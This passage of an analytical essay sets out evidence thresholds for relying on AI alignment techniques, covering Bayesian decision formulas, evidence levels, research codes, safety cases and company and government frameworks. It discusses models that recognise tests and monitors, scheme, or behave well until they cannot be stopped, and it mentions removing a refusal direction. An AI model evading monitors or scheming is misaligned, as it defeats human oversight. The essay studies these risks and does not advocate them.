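Bayes' theorem shows how strong the evidence must be. If the chance of failure was $p_0$ before the evidence came in, the evidence must multiply the odds that the technique works by more than

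$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times\frac{L}{B}$$

For someone who starts at 50% and faces a loss 999 times the benefit, that factor is 999. The matched-copy experiment described earlier had a likelihood ratio of 30 against the explanation that better training data caused the improvement. If that were the only worry, the experiment would reduce a 50% chance of failure to about 3%, which is low enough to justify relying on the technique if the loss is less than 30 times the benefit. If the worry is that the technique taught the model to recognise tests, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of failure stays at 50%.

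### What the threshold leaves out

The formula compares relying on the technique now with never relying on it, and waiting for more evidence may be better than either. Suppose $L$ is $999B$ and the chance of failure is 1%. Relying on the technique now has an expected value of about $-9B$. A further test would detect 95% of failing techniques and never reject a working one, but the delay would cost 5% of the benefit. If the developer relies on the technique only when it passes, the expected value is

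$$0.99 \times 0.95B - 0.0005 \times 999B \approx 0.44B$$

The test would be worth running even if the delay reduced the benefit by almost half. Delay can also do other harm, for example if people keep using a less safe model in the meantime.

Developers can also rely on a technique partially, by giving the model only tasks in which a failure would do limited damage. That reduces $L$ and so raises the acceptable chance of failure. Being able to withdraw a misbehaving model has a similar effect, because it limits the damage to what happens before the withdrawal. Neither measure protects much against a model that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

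Other safeguards reduce the expected loss as well. If a monitor would stop a share $s$ of failures before they did any harm, the condition becomes

$$p < \frac{B}{B+(1-s)L}$$

If $L$ is $999B$ and a monitor stops 90% of failures, the acceptable chance of failure rises from 0.1% to about 1%. This holds only if the monitor stops 90% of the failures that occur when the technique doesn't work. A model that has learned to recognise tests may also be good at recognising monitors, so a monitor that did well against clumsier models could stop far fewer of its failures.

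The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company that would receive the whole benefit $B$ but bear only 1% of a loss of $999B$ could accept a 9% chance of failure if it counted only its own gains and losses. The limit is still 0.1% when everyone's are counted. This is a good reason not to leave the choice of threshold entirely to developers, even honest ones.

### Three levels of evidence

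Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence, defined by what researchers can claim from a result. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a stated setting, according to a stated judge. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour affects safety in conditions like real use. If the supposed effect is that a model misleads people, researchers usually have to test for that effect on people.

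Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes why a behaviour occurs, which requires interventions and tests of rival explanations. For example, researchers found an internal direction that controls refusal in several open models. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their general abilities hardly changed.

Gupta and colleagues match each level of evidence to decisions it could support. Behavioural evidence can be enough for monitoring, further research, or a warning in a model's published documentation. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting or regulating a model. Causal evidence is appropriate for arguments that a system will remain safe in unfamiliar conditions. They call these pairings indicative, because the right standard also depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed danger.

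Gupta and colleagues designed the levels for claims that a model misbehaves, and the levels fit claims about remedies less well. The hypothetical developer's matched-copy experiment changes the training and observes the result, so it provides causal evidence that the technique reduced misconduct in those scenarios. It provides no functional evidence, because nobody has measured harm in use. Gupta and colleagues allow a study to reach the causal level without first reaching the functional one. But someone who heard only that a technique had "causal-mechanistic evidence" could easily think the target claim was well supported.

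### A code for researchers

Navaie's code covers how researchers produce and document a claim. It has eight principles, and Navaie tried them out on eight influential alignment papers, scoring each paper 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (meets the standard). The averages below weight all eight papers equally.

| Principle | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Publish plans in advance and release code, data and models, or justify any omissions | 0.6 |
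| Report all results, including failures, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest | 0.0 |
| Match the strength of claims to measured support | 1.0 |
| Have outsiders replicate the result or try to break it | 0.6 |
| Keep data and models available in stable, documented versions | 0.4 |
| Test adversarially and publish criticism | 0.5 |
| Keep a register of unknowns and remaining risks | 0.0 |
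| Explain what the result does and does not imply for decisions | 1.0 |

The requirements increase with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, list their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure needs independent replication or a hostile check by outsiders, a report on adversarial testing, and an audit of uncertainties. The researchers must also publish the evidence or record why they are restricting or delaying its release. Claims used to justify releasing a model must satisfy all eight principles, except where a documented exemption covers dangerous information. Under these rules, the hypothetical developer could not present its own experiment as support for the target claim until outsiders had repeated it or tried to find flaws in it.

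The audit shows that people can apply the scoring scheme, but it reveals little about alignment research today. Navaie chose the papers as illustrations, and the newest dates from 2023. A second reader scored only three of them, agreeing with the first on 83% of the scores. The discussion also wrongly puts independent verification near zero in every group of papers, although the paper's own table gives 0.75 to 1 for three of the four groups. A score of 1 means strong internal checks without outside replication, so verification is still weak, but less so than the discussion suggests.

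If only one company adopts the code, it pays for documentation and hostile replication while its competitors spend nothing. Navaie therefore wants conferences to require these practices for important safety claims, and funders to reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent results. A lottery would select some of the important claims for outside verification, and companies could not avoid it by understating the importance of their strongest claims. Navaie concedes that a rich company could still produce convincing but empty paperwork, and that nobody has tested whether papers with higher scores hold up better.

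The code makes claims easier to check, which is useful at any threshold, but it does not set one. A perfectly documented study might find that a technique has a 5% chance of failing, and whether that is acceptable would still depend on $B$ and $L$.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and the aerospace, car and other industries later adopted it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three arguments that safety cases for advanced AI typically use: that the model is unable to do serious harm, that other measures would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Evidence about an alignment technique mainly supports the last argument.

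The invented developer's case might begin with the claim that its model is safe enough to manage customer records without supervision. Three narrower claims would support it: the technique caused the fall in misconduct, the tests resemble real use, and a monitor will stop most of the remaining failures. The matched-copy experiment supports the claim that the technique caused the fall, but it provides no evidence that the tests resemble real use. Laying out the argument makes that gap obvious, whereas readers could miss it in a report that gave only the 20-fold fall.

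The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that alignment safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. In other industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly relies on the careful decisions engineers made throughout its development, as well as on tests in which it did not crash. An AI model's safety case should likewise record decisions about what to leave out of the training data, whether a new design will make the model's reasoning harder to read, and how to respond to problems after release.

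Feakins and colleagues also found errors in how some published cases use the method, such as a claim that rests directly on evidence with no argument connecting them. They object to one team's suggestion that organisational culture matters only for systems with limited abilities, arguing that more dangerous systems need careful organisations even more. Their own example starts with the goal that a system should not cause a catastrophe and considers two dangers, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each, they set out controls during development, at release and afterwards.

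The aircraft comparison is limited because alignment researchers have no accident records like aviation's to show which decisions prevent disasters. A complete history of careful decisions would help an auditor find mistakes, but nobody could yet say how much those decisions had lowered the risk. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly with advanced AI.

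Feakins and colleagues discuss deliberative alignment, a technique that trains a model to reason about written safety rules. OpenAI and Apollo Research used it to reduce the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer could treat the remaining scheming as residual risk, meaning risk that someone with the authority to accept it knowingly accepts. But the rate was measured in tests and may be higher in use, so the developer may unknowingly accept a greater risk.

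British safety regulation requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop when any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues offer this rule as a way to avoid the conclusion that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make a risk infinite and so to forbid every release. In the formula above, an infinite $L$ likewise makes the acceptable chance of failure zero. I doubt that the rule solves the problem by itself. If the loss were infinite, no expense that made it less likely could be disproportionate, so someone still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe.

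The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They think the objection applies to what engineers call "paper safety", in which a company writes the argument to justify a decision it has already made. Greenblatt's worry is still reasonable when the company that wants to release a model also writes and judges the case.

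### Who should have to prove what?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demands for more evidence can delay protection. In 1965, the year of Hill's address, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The paper compares these statements with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, partly because there was little evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties.

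Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no past data on unprecedented disasters. For example, the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and nine straight successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Casper and colleagues therefore think the first AI rules should require developers to produce and share information, and they treat a lack of evidence as a reason to adopt such rules.

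Opponents point out that premature rules also do harm. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues note that five of the 17 had ties to AI companies that their article did not list. Those ties are relevant, but they do not refute the argument. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep existing regulation until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems.

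This dispute is mainly about evidence that AI is dangerous, whereas a developer that wants to rely on an alignment technique is making a claim about safety. If the possible loss is much larger than the benefit, weak evidence of danger is enough to justify holding back, but going ahead requires strong evidence of safety. The tobacco precedent is therefore a reason not to release a model on weak evidence that it is safe. It does support adding a promising but unproven technique to a model's training as an extra precaution.

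Gupta and colleagues worry about a different harm, which arises when researchers present weak evidence as strong. Money and attention go to the wrong problems while real ones go unexamined, and repeated exaggeration makes people less willing to believe the next warning. They respond to Casper and colleagues that precaution can justify acting on uncertain evidence, for example by requiring documentation, outside evaluation or incident reports, but that nobody should describe that evidence as settled.

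This is a persuasive rule for researchers, but it is harder to control how readers interpret their findings. Gupta and colleagues note that people often take behavioural findings as proof of a model's intentions. Findings about remedies could also be overstated. A manager or minister may hear that a problem has been solved when the study found only that a technique reduced misconduct in 1,000 simulated runs.

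A standard can also be too high for anyone to meet. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might encounter, and asks whether demanding extreme proof would slow research or deter exploration. If developers refused to use any technique until someone had proved that it prevents catastrophes, they would use none, and their models would probably be less safe. Requiring less evidence for exploratory work avoids part of this problem, as does distinguishing between using a technique and relying on it.

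The right standard for relying on a technique may be one that the available evidence cannot meet. Suppose the acceptable chance of failure is one in 1,000, but the evidence cannot show that the chance is below one in 50. Raising the limit to one in 50 would be a mistake, because the difficulty of getting evidence does not make the technique safer. The developer could instead reduce the possible loss by restricting the model's access and tasks, add safeguards that fail for different reasons, or wait. The decision should account for the drawbacks of each option.

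### What companies and governments require

AI companies publish safety frameworks, policies that describe which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

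None of the frameworks showed that the company's safeguards were good enough to meet its own thresholds, and none set a clear numerical standard for protection against misuse, such as a limit on how often attempts to get round a model's refusals may succeed. The companies' plans for treating risks were weakest on assurance against loss of control, the danger for which alignment techniques matter most. The median score there was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

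Several companies specify what size of loss concerns them but not what probability of that loss they would accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Stelling and colleagues found no company that defined its acceptable risk by combining severity with probability. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment because it regarded its thresholds for that risk as exploratory. Unless a company states the probability it would accept, $p$, nobody outside the company can check whether its evidence for a technique was sufficient.

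OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also allowed them to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic wrote that it would add little risk if another developer had already created a similar danger without equivalent protection. In the formula, such a clause makes $L$ the additional loss that one company causes. That is a defensible way to count losses, but if every company used it, each could lower its standard because the others had.

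These scores measure what companies had written by late 2025. A company may do more or less than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Companies also revise their frameworks, sometimes weakening a commitment without explaining why.

The law now gives these documents some force. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. Navaie's comparison of standards associates the Code with evaluation, adversarial testing and monitoring after release. It also concludes that a company could comply fully and still produce safety research that scores poorly on the eight principles.

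California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. If a company promises only "appropriate" safeguards, a court has very little to enforce.

The newest nationwide commitments in the United States are voluntary. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

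The AI companies' safety accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The list of commitments sets no date for the auditors to finish and does not specify what they should accept as proof that a safeguard works.
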